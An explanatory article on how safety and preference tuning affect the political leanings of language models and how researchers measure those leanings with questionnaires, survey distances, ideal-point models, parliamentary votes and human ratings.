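# Political leanings of language models after safety tuning, and how to measure them

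## Safety tuning, left and right, and what it means for a model to lean

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are language models that their developers have trained further to answer questions, follow instructions and avoid harmful output. When researchers give these assistants political questionnaires, the answers are usually left of centre. People disagree about whether that result reflects the models or the questionnaires, whether safety training causes it, and what words like "left" and "biased" could mean for a program.

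Training a model to follow requests and behave safely can change its political answers a great deal. In *The Neutral Mask*, Tam (2026) gave unfinished sentences, many of them about American politics, to two versions of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model that Meta released in 2024. One sentence began "Medicare for All would", referring to a proposal to put every American on a single public health insurance plan. The base model, which Meta had trained only to predict text, completed it with "be a disaster for the American people" and went on to attack the Democrats. The instruction-tuned version, which had received the further training, described the proposal as a reform that would bring universal coverage, and took no side.

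The base model's politics changed with the kind of document that the opening words suggested, so it would be wrong to call it right-wing. It continued "Abortion access in America should be" with "a right, not a privilege", but it continued a sentence about the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, in the Foundation's own voice. The tuned version answered all the political prompts with balanced summaries, which is odd if questionnaires place tuned models on the left. Tam's explanation is that a questionnaire makes the model agree or disagree, while an unfinished sentence lets it list arguments on both sides. This is a plausible conjecture, but Tam didn't test it, because all 84 prompts were unfinished sentences. If it is right, any claim about whether a model leans must also specify the task the model was given.

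### From text predictor to assistant

Developers first train a language model to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in an enormous quantity of text, adjusting the model whenever its prediction is off. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI whose training data are public and whose first phase of training used up to 5.9 trillion tokens. Training a model to predict text produces a base model, which can continue a campaign speech or a party manifesto but may well continue a question with more questions instead of an answer.

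The next stage is supervised training on example answers. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) described the method that later work followed. The team at OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, had them write good answers to prompts, and trained the base model GPT-3 to imitate those answers. The training set had only about 13,000 prompts.

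Preference training follows, since people often find it easier to say which of two answers is better than to write an excellent one. Ouyang's contractors ranked between four and nine answers to the same prompt. A second model, the reward model, then learned to give each answer a score r that predicts the rankings. A common assumption links scores to preferences:

P(answer 1 beats answer 2) = σ(r₁ − r₂), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

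An answer that scores one point higher should therefore win about 73% of comparisons. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model so that its answers score higher, with a penalty for moving too far from the supervised version. This process is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). If raters slightly prefer hedged answers about abortion to blunt ones, the scores reflect that preference and the model learns to hedge more.

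Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to do without the reward model. They started from the fact that the best solution to the RLHF problem already has the reward inside it. Write π for the probability that the trained model gives an answer, π₀ for the probability under the starting model, and β for the strength of the penalty on drift. The reward then equals β log(π/π₀), plus a term that cancels when one compares two answers to the same prompt. So one can train directly on pairs, with w the preferred answer and l the rejected one, by minimising

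−log σ( β log[π(w)/π₀(w)] − β log[π(l)/π₀(l)] )

Training makes the preferred answer more likely and the rejected one less likely, and it adjusts the model most on pairs that the model still ranks in the wrong order. Meta used this method for Llama 3.1 without reinforcement learning, so "RLHF" is often a loose name for preference training in general.

Anthropic replaced some of the raters with written principles. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) had a model answer a harmful request, criticise its answer using a principle, and rewrite it, and then trained on the rewritten answers. In a later stage, the model picked the better of two answers according to a principle. Its picks replaced human judgments of harmlessness, while human raters still judged helpfulness. One of the instructions is to find whatever is "harmful, unethical, racist, sexist, toxic, dangerous, or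 illegal". Most people would agree to such a list in the abstract. Any political lean would enter when the model applies the list to particular cases, because left and right disagree about which remarks on immigration count as racist.

Recent recipes combine several of these steps. Olmo 3 is trained first on supervised examples, then with direct preference optimisation, and then with reinforcement learning that relies heavily on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics. In many of its preference pairs, a large model wrote the preferred answer and a much smaller model wrote the rejected one, with no human rater involved.

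### Which part is the safety tuning

Safety tuning is the part of later training that teaches a model to avoid harmful, hateful or false output. Safety examples are usually mixed with other training data rather than used in a separate stage. In the data for Olmo 3 Instruct, the chat version of Olmo 3, three collections of safety prompts make up about 5% of the supervised prompts and about 10% of the preference prompts. The rest includes mathematics, code and ordinary conversation.

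Training for other purposes can also change how safe a model is, and safety training can change its other abilities. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) reports how often the smaller Olmo 3 models gave unsafe answers on SORRY-Bench, a set of requests that a safe model should turn down. The rate was 39.0% for the base model, 3.0% after the supervised stage of the chat version, and 3.9% at the end of training. Safety prompts make up a twentieth of the data in the supervised stage, but they may not account for the whole fall. The rate also fell, to 10.3%, in a version that went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning on precise instruction-following, though it rose to 55.7% in a version trained the same way on data labelled "General". When Ettinger and colleagues added safety examples to a trial mix on an earlier Olmo model, its score on a coding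 test dropped from 23.2 to 14.0.

Ordinary training examples can have political content too. According to *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025), the stances in a set of supervised examples leaned the same way as those in the pretraining text, but were significantly stronger on five of eight policy issues, including the welfare state and environmental protection.

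To isolate the effect of safety tuning, researchers would ideally compare two models that differ only in harmlessness training. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) came close in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They collected separate preference data on helpfulness and harm, then trained some models on the helpfulness data alone and others on both. Developers seldom release such pairs, so most researchers have to compare a base model with a finished assistant. Any difference they find could come from the safety examples or from changes in instruction following, tone or format.

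### The aim: helpful, honest and harmless

Much of this training aims to make models "helpful, honest, and harmless". *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021) used this standard phrase to define an aligned AI system. A helpful assistant makes a clear attempt at the task and asks for details it lacks. An honest one gives accurate information, is right 80% of the time when it claims 80% confidence, and does not misrepresent its own abilities. A harmless one refuses to assist with dangerous acts and is not offensive or discriminatory, "either directly or through subtext or bias".

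The same paper warns that the three criteria conflict, that all of them are at least somewhat subjective, and that people and cultures differ over what counts as harm. It makes whoever deploys the system responsible for defining the criteria. Raters then do much of the defining. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that their method aligned the model to the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their labellers and researchers, rather than to broader human values. The crowdworkers who supplied Anthropic's separate judgments of helpfulness and harm mostly interpreted those words as they saw fit. This clearly leaves room for raters' political views to affect their judgments, but it is not evidence that they did.

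### Left and right

"Left" and "right" cover at least two questions. The economic question is how far the state should tax, redistribute and regulate. The social question is how far law and custom should uphold tradition, order and national community over individual choice and the claims of minorities. People who lean left on one often lean left on the other, but libertarians want low taxes and legal drugs, and many voters want generous pensions and strict limits on immigration. A single left-right scale may place both groups in the middle, for opposite reasons. The Political Compass Test, the web quiz that researchers have used most on language models, reports two scores partly to distinguish such people.

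The labels also change meaning between countries. The study of training data includes "Liberal Society" and "Liberal Economic Policy" among its policy issues. In much of Europe, a liberal economic policy means free markets and belongs to the right, whereas in the United States a liberal on economics wants more government. Support for tax-funded health care for everyone marks a person as left-wing in the United States, but it hardly distinguishes the main parties in Britain. The same answers could therefore put a model left of centre in one country and be unremarkable in the other, so a claim that a model leans left or right should specify the country as well as the dimension.

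### Four things people call political bias

The phrase "political bias" covers at least four different things, and a model can have any one of them without the rest.

Most questionnaire studies measure the position a model takes when it has to choose. A model that must agree or disagree with "The government should regulate corporations more" cannot reply that there are arguments on both sides. When a test offers a neutral option, tuned models choose it more often than base models. In *Whose Side Are You On?* (2026), Google's Gemma-3-12B gave neutral responses 22.1% of the time after tuning, up from 3.1% before. A neutral option can therefore hide a lean that a forced choice would reveal.

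Unequal treatment of opposing requests is a separate matter, since nobody asks for the model's opinion. A tester asks for an essay in favour of gun control and another against it, and compares the two. *Poli-Bias* (2026), which deals with international conflicts, gives a useful list of what to compare:

- whether one side gets loaded words and the other neutral ones;
- whether similar acts become an "incident" in one case and a "massacre" in the other;
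- whether one side gets five detailed arguments and the other two brief points;
- whether the model holds both sides to the same legal and ethical standards.

In *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) treat refusal as one way to approximate neutrality, but note that a model that refuses only one side's requests may be biased as a system. This bias would not be visible in any single answer.

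Slant is the political direction that a reader sees in a piece of text. *Definitional Sensitivity in Media Bias Detection* (2026) separates three sources of slant: openly favourable or unfavourable judgments, the choice of issues to cover, and the framing of identical facts as a success or a failure. An article with no loaded adjectives can still be slanted if it leaves out whatever embarrasses one party. The reader may also be another language model. In *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026), a grader (a model that scores another model's answers against written instructions) compares each answer with a left-wing text and a right-wing text, and rates it from 1, strongly left, to 5, strongly right. A score of 3 means balanced between those two texts, so a different pair could move the midpoint.

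A model can also make factual errors that favour one side, such as overstating job growth under one party and understating it under the other. The standard here is accuracy, which can conflict with balance. Hagendorff (2025), in *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models*, points out that a model trained for honesty will correct people who deny climate change or the efficacy of vaccines. Such denial is more common on the far right, so the model may look biased to some users even when it has made no error.

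A model's score on a political quiz may not show whether it treats left and right equally. Suppose a model answers a 20-item quiz with ten left-wing choices and ten right-wing ones, which puts it exactly in the centre. Asked for a speech in favour of higher taxes on the rich, it writes a rousing page. Asked for a speech against them, it writes four lukewarm sentences and adds a warning about inequality. A second model picks the left-wing option on all twenty items, but writes both speeches equally well and gets every figure right. Someone who wants help with a speech should prefer the second model, even though the quiz rates the first as more balanced.

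### What it takes to say that a model leans

*The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) defines a model's ideology by its behaviour. When people question a model repeatedly on political matters, it expresses fairly stable patterns of positions, which researchers can place on the scales they use for human politicians and voters. The paper uses "ideology" as shorthand for that regularity, without claiming anything about beliefs or inner states. Political scientists do much the same when they place senators from left to right by their votes.

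Stable answers count as a lean only if they also vary with the content of the questions. *Leveraging In-Context Learning for Political Bias Testing of LLMs* (2025) reports that the base version of an OLMo model answered "no" all 1,222 times. Those answers are perfectly stable, but a political score based on them would depend entirely on how many of the questions happened to have "no" as the left-wing answer.

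Measured leanings also depend on the instructions. Aldahoul and colleagues told their models to answer as a voter, a judge or a member of Congress, and they describe the results as positions expressed in that role. Averages can mislead too. Across 43 models, the researchers found that an overall moderate position was the net result of strongly partisan positions on particular topics, some to the left and some to the right. Such a model leans left or right on topics like abortion or taxes even if it does not lean overall.

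The same authors avoid the term "political bias" for a good reason. In statistics, bias is the gap between an estimate and the truth, so political bias would be the gap between a model's position and neutrality, which has no agreed definition. Fisher and colleagues doubt that there could be one. They argue that the moderate views between left and right are political positions themselves, and that taking no position favours whichever side is already stronger. They propose eight approximations of neutrality instead, some of which conflict, such as refusing to answer and setting out all the reasonable views.

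The objection rules out claims of bias that name no standard. A study can name its standard, as *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026) does. It had language models rate the neutrality of articles from Wikipedia and from Grokipedia, the encyclopedia that Elon Musk's company xAI produces with AI, and gave them a definition based on Wikipedia's rule of a neutral point of view. In a check on 100 pairs of articles without the definition, 86.25% of the ratings stayed exactly the same and 95.8% did not flip between positive and negative, so the ratings evidently did not depend much on the definition's wording. The check cannot show whether Wikipedia's rule is the right standard, because the models may have learned something like that rule in their own training.

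AI laboratories that publish bias scores set their own standards, so a model could meet one laboratory's standard and fail another's. Saying that a model leans left requires a scale and a description of the test, and calling it biased also requires saying where on that scale it should be.

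## Questionnaires and how answers become a political position

To place a model on a political scale, researchers choose questions, put them to the model, extract answers from its responses, and turn those answers into a score. Most then compare the score with the answers of parties, politicians or voters. Researchers can reasonably do each step in several ways, and their choices can lead to different conclusions about the same model.

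### Getting an answer out of a model

Maxim Lott, a television producer, runs the website Tracking AI, which gives chatbots the Political Compass Test every day. He took the idea from David Rozado, a researcher who had earlier given chatbots several political tests. The prompt limits the model to the choices provided, from "Strongly Disagree" to "Strongly Agree", requires it to put its choice in bold, and allows a few sentences of justification. If the model refuses, Lott asks again, up to ten times. If it still refuses, he records the refusal and scores its most recent answer from an earlier day. This keeps the data complete, but a model that almost always refuses gets the same kind of score as one that answers immediately.

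Other researchers ask for an opinion directly or assign a role. *Large Means Left* (2025) reports a test of models on a German election quiz. Each prompt began "You are a honest bot who evaluates political statements with your opinion", then gave a statement and the question "Do you agree?" Aldahoul and colleagues told models to pretend to be a U.S. voter and to reply to policy proposals with a single word, such as "Support" or "Oppose". A model could sensibly answer the two prompts differently, because an honest bot and an American voter need not have the same opinions.

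The simplest way to extract an answer is to find the chosen option in the model's text. This is harder when models reason at length before answering, so *Large Means Left* told them to put the final answer between special markers. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) instead used the probabilities a model assigns to every possible next token before it writes one. Suppose that after a question with options A to D, the model gives A 0.30, B 0.15, C 0.05 and D zero, with the other half spread over unrelated words. The method ignores the unrelated words and rescales the four options' probabilities to add up to 1, which gives 0.60, 0.30, 0.10 and 0. When a question had an option to refuse, the paper measured its probability separately.

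Probabilities keep information that a single answer loses. If a researcher recorded only the most likely answer, a model that is 51% likely to agree and one that is 99% likely to agree would normally both get the score for "agree". But the rescaling can also make a model look more willing to answer than it is, as in the example, where half of the model's probability was on responses other than the options.

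### The questionnaires and their scores

The Political Compass Test has 62 statements. *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models* (2025) sorts them by subject: 18 concern personal social values, 14 the economy, 12 wider society, 7 the country and the world, 6 sex and 5 religion. Respondents must strongly disagree, disagree, agree or strongly agree, with no neutral option. The economic and social scores each run from −10 to +10. Negative scores mean economically left on the first and socially libertarian on the second. To explain why it added the social axis in 2001, the Political Compass, the organisation behind the test, gives the example of France's National Front, which people usually called far right although some of its economic policies were to the left of the Socialists'.

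The organisation does not publish its scoring formula. Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the digital spectrum*, worked it out by submitting 372 random sets of answers and fitting a linear model to the resulting scores. On 50 sets not used in the fitting, the model's predictions were typically off by about 0.003 points. They found that 18 statements affect only the economic score and 43 affect only the social score. The remaining statement, about restraining monopolies in a free market, has no effect on either score.

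Changing an answer from one extreme to the other shifts the economic score by an average of 1.11 points for an economic statement, and the social score by 0.47 points for a social one. Multiplying each shift by the number of statements on its axis gives about 20 points, the full width of the scale. The economic score therefore depends on fewer answers, and each one matters more than twice as much. The economic score is also noisier. Under the reconstructed weights, random answers produce scores with a standard deviation of about 2.0 points on the economic axis and 1.2 on the social axis.

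Random answers average to zero, so a score near the centre may come from moderate views, strong views that cancel out, or answers that have little to do with the statements. The test's makers fixed the zero point in 2001, and it is not the position of the average voter. Debevc and colleagues recommend reading scores as relative positions within the test's framework. There is a separate dispute over whether the test is valid for language models at all.

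Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, sorts people into types instead of placing them on an axis. For the current version of its Political Typology, Kiley, Oliphant and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Red vs. Blue*, surveyed 10,357 American adults and used 30 questions about government, the economy and culture. A clustering program grouped people with similar answers, without using their party, and the researchers settled on nine groups. The online quiz uses 24 of the questions and assigns people to the group whose typical answers are closest to theirs, without accounting for how much they care about each issue (Pew Research Center, *About the Political Typology*).

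A type can preserve a combination of views that an axis would average away. The largest group, Order and Opportunity Left, makes up 18% of adults in Pew Research Center's figures. Its members are economically liberal, but they worry more about crime and are more supportive of limits on immigration than the other mostly Democratic groups. A model with those views might look mildly left-wing on a single scale. But a group's name does not show how close a model came to being placed in another group. The groups also change with each edition, so an older result cannot simply carry over. For example, the 2021 typology included Establishment Liberals, a group that no longer exists. Kiley and colleagues warn that technical decisions in the clustering can change the groups dramatically, although the versions they tried had many features in common.

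Voting-advice questionnaires compare a person's views with those of political parties. The best known is the German Wahl-O-Mat, which the Federal Agency for Civic Education updates before every major election. A team that includes political scientists, statisticians and young voters selects the statements, according to *A Cautionary Tale About "Neutrally" Informative AI Tools* (2025). Users agree, disagree or stay neutral, and the program ranks the parties by how closely their official positions match the user's answers. *Reasoning Boosts Opinion Alignment in LLMs* (2026) uses data from smartvote, a similar Swiss tool, where candidates from six parties answered the same 60 questions. Because these tools compare answers with real parties, they give "left" a concrete local meaning. But parties agree with each other on many statements, so 70% agreement with the Greens is hard to interpret without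 the figure for the Christian Democrats.

*Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) gave both kinds of test to models that researchers had trained further on left-coded or right-coded material. One model, Music-Right, scored +3.38 on the economic axis of the Political Compass and +6.10 on the social axis, and agreed most with the rightmost party in the German parliament. Another, Econ-Right-Assistant, scored +1.38 and −5.95, which is slightly right-wing on economics and strongly libertarian. Its closest match in Germany was the FDP, a party that favours free markets and civil liberties, which is roughly what that score would suggest. The two tests agree well here, but these models had unusually strong political leanings, and the tests might agree less for models nearer the centre.

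National surveys are useful because a representative sample of people has already answered the questions. Santurkar's team used 1,498 questions from 15 Pew polls to compare models with the American public and with 60 groups within it, such as Democrats or people over 65. Aldahoul's team used the Cooperative Election Study, in which 60,000 Americans answer questions about policies such as an assault-rifle ban. With data like these, researchers can report which people a model's answers resemble, without relying on a quiz-maker to decide where the centre is.

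### Measuring the distance from a group of voters

Santurkar and colleagues introduced the standard way of making that comparison for language models, which uses the Wasserstein distance. This is the smallest total movement needed to turn one set of answers into another. Moving 10% of the answers by one option adds 0.10 to the distance, and moving them by two options adds 0.20. Simpler measures of overlap ignore the order of the options. If everyone in a survey answered "a great deal", such a measure would give the same score to a model that answered "a fair amount" and one that answered "not at all".

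A made-up example is the question "How much should the government do to reduce income inequality?", with options from A ("a great deal") to D ("nothing").

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| Republicans | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| Model | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0 |

To find the distance, add up each row from the left and compare the running totals. The model's totals after A, B and C are 0.60, 0.90 and 1.00. The Democrats' totals are 0.50, 0.80 and 0.95, and the Republicans' are 0.10, 0.30 and 0.60. The gaps then give

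model to Democrats: 0.10 + 0.10 + 0.05 = 0.25

model to Republicans: 0.50 + 0.60 + 0.40 = 1.50

With four options, the largest possible distance is 3, which occurs when everybody on one side picks A and everybody on the other picks D. Dividing by 3 puts the distances on a scale from 0 to 1, giving 0.083 for Democrats and 0.50 for Republicans. Santurkar's team subtracted each normalised distance from 1 and averaged over all the questions, so a higher score means a closer match.

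The model in the example is much closer to Democrats than to Republicans. It is also further from Republicans than Democrats are, since the two parties are 0.42 apart. The comparison with Republicans is needed because the distance from Democrats alone doesn't show which side of them a model is on. A model that answered 0.40, 0.30, 0.20 and 0.10 would also be 0.083 away from Democrats, but on the Republican side.

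A model can also be far from every group because its answers vary too little. In the 2023 results, an early OpenAI base model called ada scored 0.798 for its match with liberals and 0.810 for its match with conservatives. The tuned model text-davinci-003 scored 0.721 and 0.683. It was closer to liberals than to conservatives, but it matched both groups less well than ada did. Its answers were often nearly unanimous, with over 99% approval of Joe Biden on one question, whereas real groups always include some people who disagree. The gap between the two scores is therefore a better guide to a model's lean than either score alone. These models are long obsolete, but the measure is still used. *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data* (2025), for instance, used it to check whether extra training brought a model's answers closer to those of particular groups.

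### Ideal points

Averaging distances treats every question as equally informative about politics. Political scientists who study legislatures usually avoid this by estimating an ideal point for each person: the position on a scale that best explains the person's whole pattern of choices. A common version, the two-parameter item response model, assumes that

P(conservative answer) = σ(a(θ − b))

Here θ is the respondent's ideal point, with higher values further right, and σ is the same function that turned differences in reward into probabilities in preference training. Each question has its own b, the position at which a respondent is equally likely to answer either way, and its own a, which measures how sharply the question separates respondents to the left of b from those to the right.

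If b is 0.5 and a is 2, a respondent at −1 has a 5% probability of giving the conservative answer, and a respondent at +1 has a 73% probability. If a were only 0.2, the probabilities would be 43% and 52%, and researchers would learn almost nothing about the respondent's politics from the answer. Researchers see only the answers, so they use software to find the values of θ, a and b that best explain them. Questions that don't divide left from right get a small a and hardly affect anyone's position. The scale has no natural direction, so researchers also have to choose which end is conservative. For the Supreme Court, Aldahoul's team fixed Antonin Scalia on the conservative side and Ruth Bader Ginsburg on the liberal side.

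Principal component analysis does a similar job with less theory. It weights the questions to spread respondents' total scores as widely as possible. Questions whose answers tend to go together get large weights, so someone's answer on gun control counts for more if it helps to predict their answers on abortion and climate. In American surveys, the resulting scale mostly runs from Democrats to Republicans. In Aldahoul's voter data, though, the scale captured only 32% of the variation in the answers.

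### The same models beside legislators, justices and voters

In the 2026 version of their paper, Aldahoul and colleagues used these methods to place 43 models on the same scales as three groups of Americans. The models responded to descriptions of real bills and court cases and to questions from the election survey, each time in the matching role. Each comparison leaves out a few models, mostly because they refused too often.

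| Compared with | Material | Where the models fall |
|---|---|---|
| 1,327 members of Congress | 1,221 votes on bills since 2007 | Spread across the gap between the parties |
| 16 Supreme Court justices | 1,749 cases from 2006 to 2026 | All to the left of Chief Justice Roberts, some further left than any justice |
| 60,000 voters | 46 survey questions from 2022 | All on the Democratic side, many near or beyond the average strong Democrat |

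On the voters' scale, people who call themselves strong Democrats average about −3 and strong Republicans about +4.2. GPT-4o and Gemma 27B are among the models to the left of the average strong Democrat. Even the most conservative models, which include Claude Sonnet 4.6, are only slightly to the right of the average weak Democrat. The same models look moderate compared with legislators. The paper also describes them as very liberal on a second congressional axis, which political scientists associate with civil rights. This result is hard to interpret because the paper is inconsistent about which end of that axis is liberal.

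The researchers attribute the difference to survey questions being politically obvious, while bills and court cases often are not. Anyone who follows American politics knows which side wants to ban assault rifles. A short description of a spending bill may give no hint of which party wrote it, and a model that cannot tell the sides apart will vote with each some of the time. A member of Congress also knows who sponsored the bill and how party leaders want their members to vote. The voting record therefore measures party loyalty as well as opinion, and a model belongs to no party. Many Supreme Court decisions are unanimous or nearly so, which is why most models agree with Republican and Democratic appointees at similar rates even though the ideal points put them on the left.

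The models rank differently in the two comparisons, which supports this explanation, because they should keep roughly the same order if both scales measured a single underlying lean. Phi 3.5 MoE, a Microsoft model, is among the most liberal models when compared with legislators and among the most conservative when compared with voters. GLM 5 Turbo, from the Chinese company Z.ai, shows the opposite pattern, but it is weaker evidence because it often failed to give a plain answer when the researchers reworded the survey prompt. The survey comparison is better evidence for a claim about policy opinions, because its questions are about policies and its respondents are not bound by a party whip.

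### What an average can hide

Aldahoul's finding that strong opposing positions can lie behind a moderate average rests partly on a measure of how mixed the answers were. The team coded every conservative answer as +1 and every liberal answer as −1, and calculated the variance. If p is the share of conservative answers, the average is p − (1 − p), or 2p − 1. Every squared answer equals 1, so the variance is

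1 − (2p − 1)² = 4p(1 − p)

The variance is 0 when all the answers are on one side and 1 when they split evenly. The models averaged 0.60, which corresponds to about 18% conservative answers, or 8 or 9 of the 46 questions. (Answers that were 82% conservative would give the same variance, but these models lean left.) The median voter's variance was 0.79, or a split of about 27 to 73. Strong Democrats and Republicans averaged 0.61, so the models' answers were about as one-sided as theirs.

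Aldahoul and colleagues call this measure ideological consistency, but that name may overstate what it measures. The variance depends only on p, the share of conservative answers, so it adds no information beyond that share. A voter who supports background checks for gun buyers but opposes a ban on rifles holds a coherent moderate position, yet gives one liberal answer and one conservative answer and so is scored as maximally inconsistent. Their second measure is based on how precisely an item response model can locate each respondent. It has a similar problem because, as the paper acknowledges, that precision is greatest in the middle of the scale, where most of the questions are.

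The formula also helps check the explanation about bills and cases. There the researchers coded each of a model's votes by whether it matched the majority of Republicans or of Democrats. The median variance for court cases was 0.99, a split of about 55 to 45, which fits the idea that the models could not tell the sides apart. For bills it was 0.66, a split of about 79 to 21, so the typical model sided with one party on nearly four fifths of the votes, although the paper describes this too as essentially an even split. That is still far less partisan than the median member of Congress, who votes with their party about 95% of the time (a variance of 0.19).

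Scores for individual issues are better evidence of whether strong positions cancel out. On each issue in the table, 0 is the average strong Democrat's position and 1 is the average strong Republican's. The figures are from Aldahoul's analysis of the 2022 survey, except the bottom row, which is a plain average of the eight issues.

| Issue | Median voter | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Grok 4 | Phi 3.5 MoE |
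|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health care | 0.39 | −0.21 | −0.21 | −0.21 | −0.21 |
| Gun control | 0.33 | −0.02 | 1.05 | 1.05 | 1.13 |
| Immigration | 0.44 | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| Abortion | 0.26 | −0.34 | 0.70 | −0.34 | 0.65 |
| Climate | 0.14 | −0.26 | 0.37 | −0.02 | −0.65 |
| Police | 0.43 | −0.52 | 0.44 | −0.18 | 1.45 |
| Government spending | 0.25 | −0.24 | −0.24 | −0.24 | 0.02 |
| Executive orders | 0.17 | −0.15 | 0.11 | 0.11 | −0.15 |
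| Plain average | 0.30 | −0.22 | 0.34 | 0.08 | 0.28 |

Phi 3.5 MoE has almost the same average as the median voter, but it is to the right of strong Republicans on guns and police and well to the left of strong Democrats on climate. Anyone who knew only its average would be badly wrong about its answers on any of these issues. GPT-4o is at or to the left of strong Democrats on every issue, so its average is a fair description.

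Phi is not typical, however. On these survey questions, strong conservative positions rarely offset the liberal ones. Across all models and issues, about half of the positions were more liberal than the average strong Democrat's, and only about 3% were more conservative than the average strong Republican's. Most models were to the left of strong Democrats on health care, government spending, climate and welfare, and between the two parties on gun control, immigration and taxes.

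A score to the left of strong Democrats is also less extreme than it sounds, because the benchmark is an average over many people, some of whom give a few conservative answers. A model that picks the liberal option every time will usually score to the left of that average. Most of the models have exactly the same health care score, −0.21, probably because they always picked the liberal option.

Each issue score depends on only a few questions, and some scores change a lot when the questions change. Claude Sonnet 4.6, Grok 4 and Phi 3.5 MoE scored 0.99, 1.36 and 1.63 on the 2024 survey's questions about guns and police, so their conservative answers in that area do not seem to result from the particular questions in the 2022 survey. But Claude's abortion score fell from 0.70 on the 2022 survey to −0.21 on the 2024 survey, each of which had six questions on abortion.

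## Ratings by experts, the public and other models

Some researchers place a model on the political spectrum by having it vote on questions that parliaments have voted on, then comparing its votes with the parties'. Parliaments vote on far more questions than any survey covers, and political scientists have already placed the parties on the spectrum. Other researchers let the model write freely and have people, or another model, judge the political slant of the text.

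### Locating a model among parties

In the Chapel Hill Expert Survey, political scientists score European parties on scales from 0 to 10. One scale covers economics, from left (0) to right (10). Another covers culture, from green, alternative and libertarian (0) to traditional, authoritarian and nationalist (10). The experts judge a party on everything they know about it, so the scores don't depend on the choice of quiz questions.

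In *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records*, Chen, Burakowski and colleagues (2026) used these scores to place eight general models, one Norwegian model and one Spanish model. They showed each model the operative part of real motions, which states what should happen, but not the preamble, because it often argues for the motion. The models had to answer "for" or "against", but could also abstain on the Spanish motions, as members of the Spanish parliament can.

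| Country | Motions | Parties | Models agreed most with | Models agreed least with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands, 2022–2024 | 2,701 | 15 | Socialists, Party for the Animals, GreenLeft–Labour, DENK | Party for Freedom, Forum for Democracy |
| Norway, 2018–2024 | 10,584 | 9 | Red, Socialist Left, Greens | Conservatives, Progress Party |
| Spain, 2016–2025 | 2,480 | 10 | Left-wing parties | People's Party, Vox |

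The researchers turned votes into positions using a regression fitted only on the parties. The regression relates the parties' votes to their expert scores, so it can predict a score for any voter, including a language model. To check it, the researchers left out one party at a time and predicted its scores from its votes. These predictions accounted for between 81% and 97% of the variation in the expert scores.

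Chen and colleagues conclude that the models are centre-left on economics and progressive on culture. The Norwegian results fit this conclusion, since the models landed near Labour and the parties to its left. In Spain they landed between the moderate left and the centre. The Dutch results fit less well, because the models scored about 4 to 6 on economics, the middle of the scale, and about 5 to 6 on culture, where the progressive parties score 1 to 2. Yet the same models agreed most often with Dutch left-wing parties.

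Both ways of using the votes have weaknesses that could produce such a mismatch. A model that tends to answer "for" will agree most with whichever parties support the most motions, even if its answers don't depend on what the motions say. The regression learned from at most 15 parties, all of which vote largely as blocs, so its data included nothing like a model that follows no party line. The models also date from 2024 or earlier, and most are small, so the study is better evidence that the method can work than of how today's assistants lean.

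Its other experiment avoids these problems. The researchers attributed each motion to one party after another, without changing its text, and counted how the model's votes changed. For example, if naming a party turns 100 of 1,000 votes from "for" to "against" and 20 the other way, support falls by 8 percentage points. Naming right-wing and far-right parties lowered support most consistently, and GPT-4o mini showed this pattern strongly in all three countries. A preference for certain policies can't explain the drop, because the policies were identical. But some reactions had no left-right pattern. Llama 2 7B became more supportive when almost any Spanish party was named, and Mistral 7B became less supportive when almost any Norwegian party was named.

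### How people rate a text

Someone who rates an essay has to decide what counts as slant, so a careful study gives its raters written definitions. *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2026) used five labels for texts about Swedish political proposals. "Only pro" means the text argues for the proposal and never mentions the other side, while "mostly pro" allows some caveats. The middle label covers text that is balanced, purely descriptive or unclear, and two "con" labels mirror the "pro" ones. Refusals have a separate label because they take no position on the proposal.

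Raters should also not know which model wrote the text. Someone who knows that a paragraph came from Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, may see a conservative slant that they would have missed if they thought ChatGPT had written it. Researchers can remove the names and shuffle the order, although a regular user may still recognise a model's style.

Two or more people then rate the same texts, and the researchers check how often the raters agree. The raw rate of agreement can mislead when one label is much more common than the others. In this made-up example, two raters judge whether each of 100 pairs of essays treats left and right equally.

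| | Rater B: equal | Rater B: unequal | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater A: equal | 82 | 8 | 90 |
| Rater A: unequal | 7 | 3 | 10 |
| Total | 89 | 11 | 100 |

The raters agree on 85 pairs, which sounds good. But if each had handed out the same number of labels at random, they would still have agreed on about 81, because 0.90 × 0.89 + 0.10 × 0.11 = 0.812. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It takes the agreement beyond chance and divides it by the most that was possible:

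κ = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance) = (0.85 − 0.812) / (1 − 0.812) ≈ 0.20

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. If both raters had used the two labels equally often, the same 85% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.70. But the low value reflects a real problem, because the raters agreed on only three of the 18 pairs that at least one of them marked as unequal, and those 18 matter most in a study of bias.

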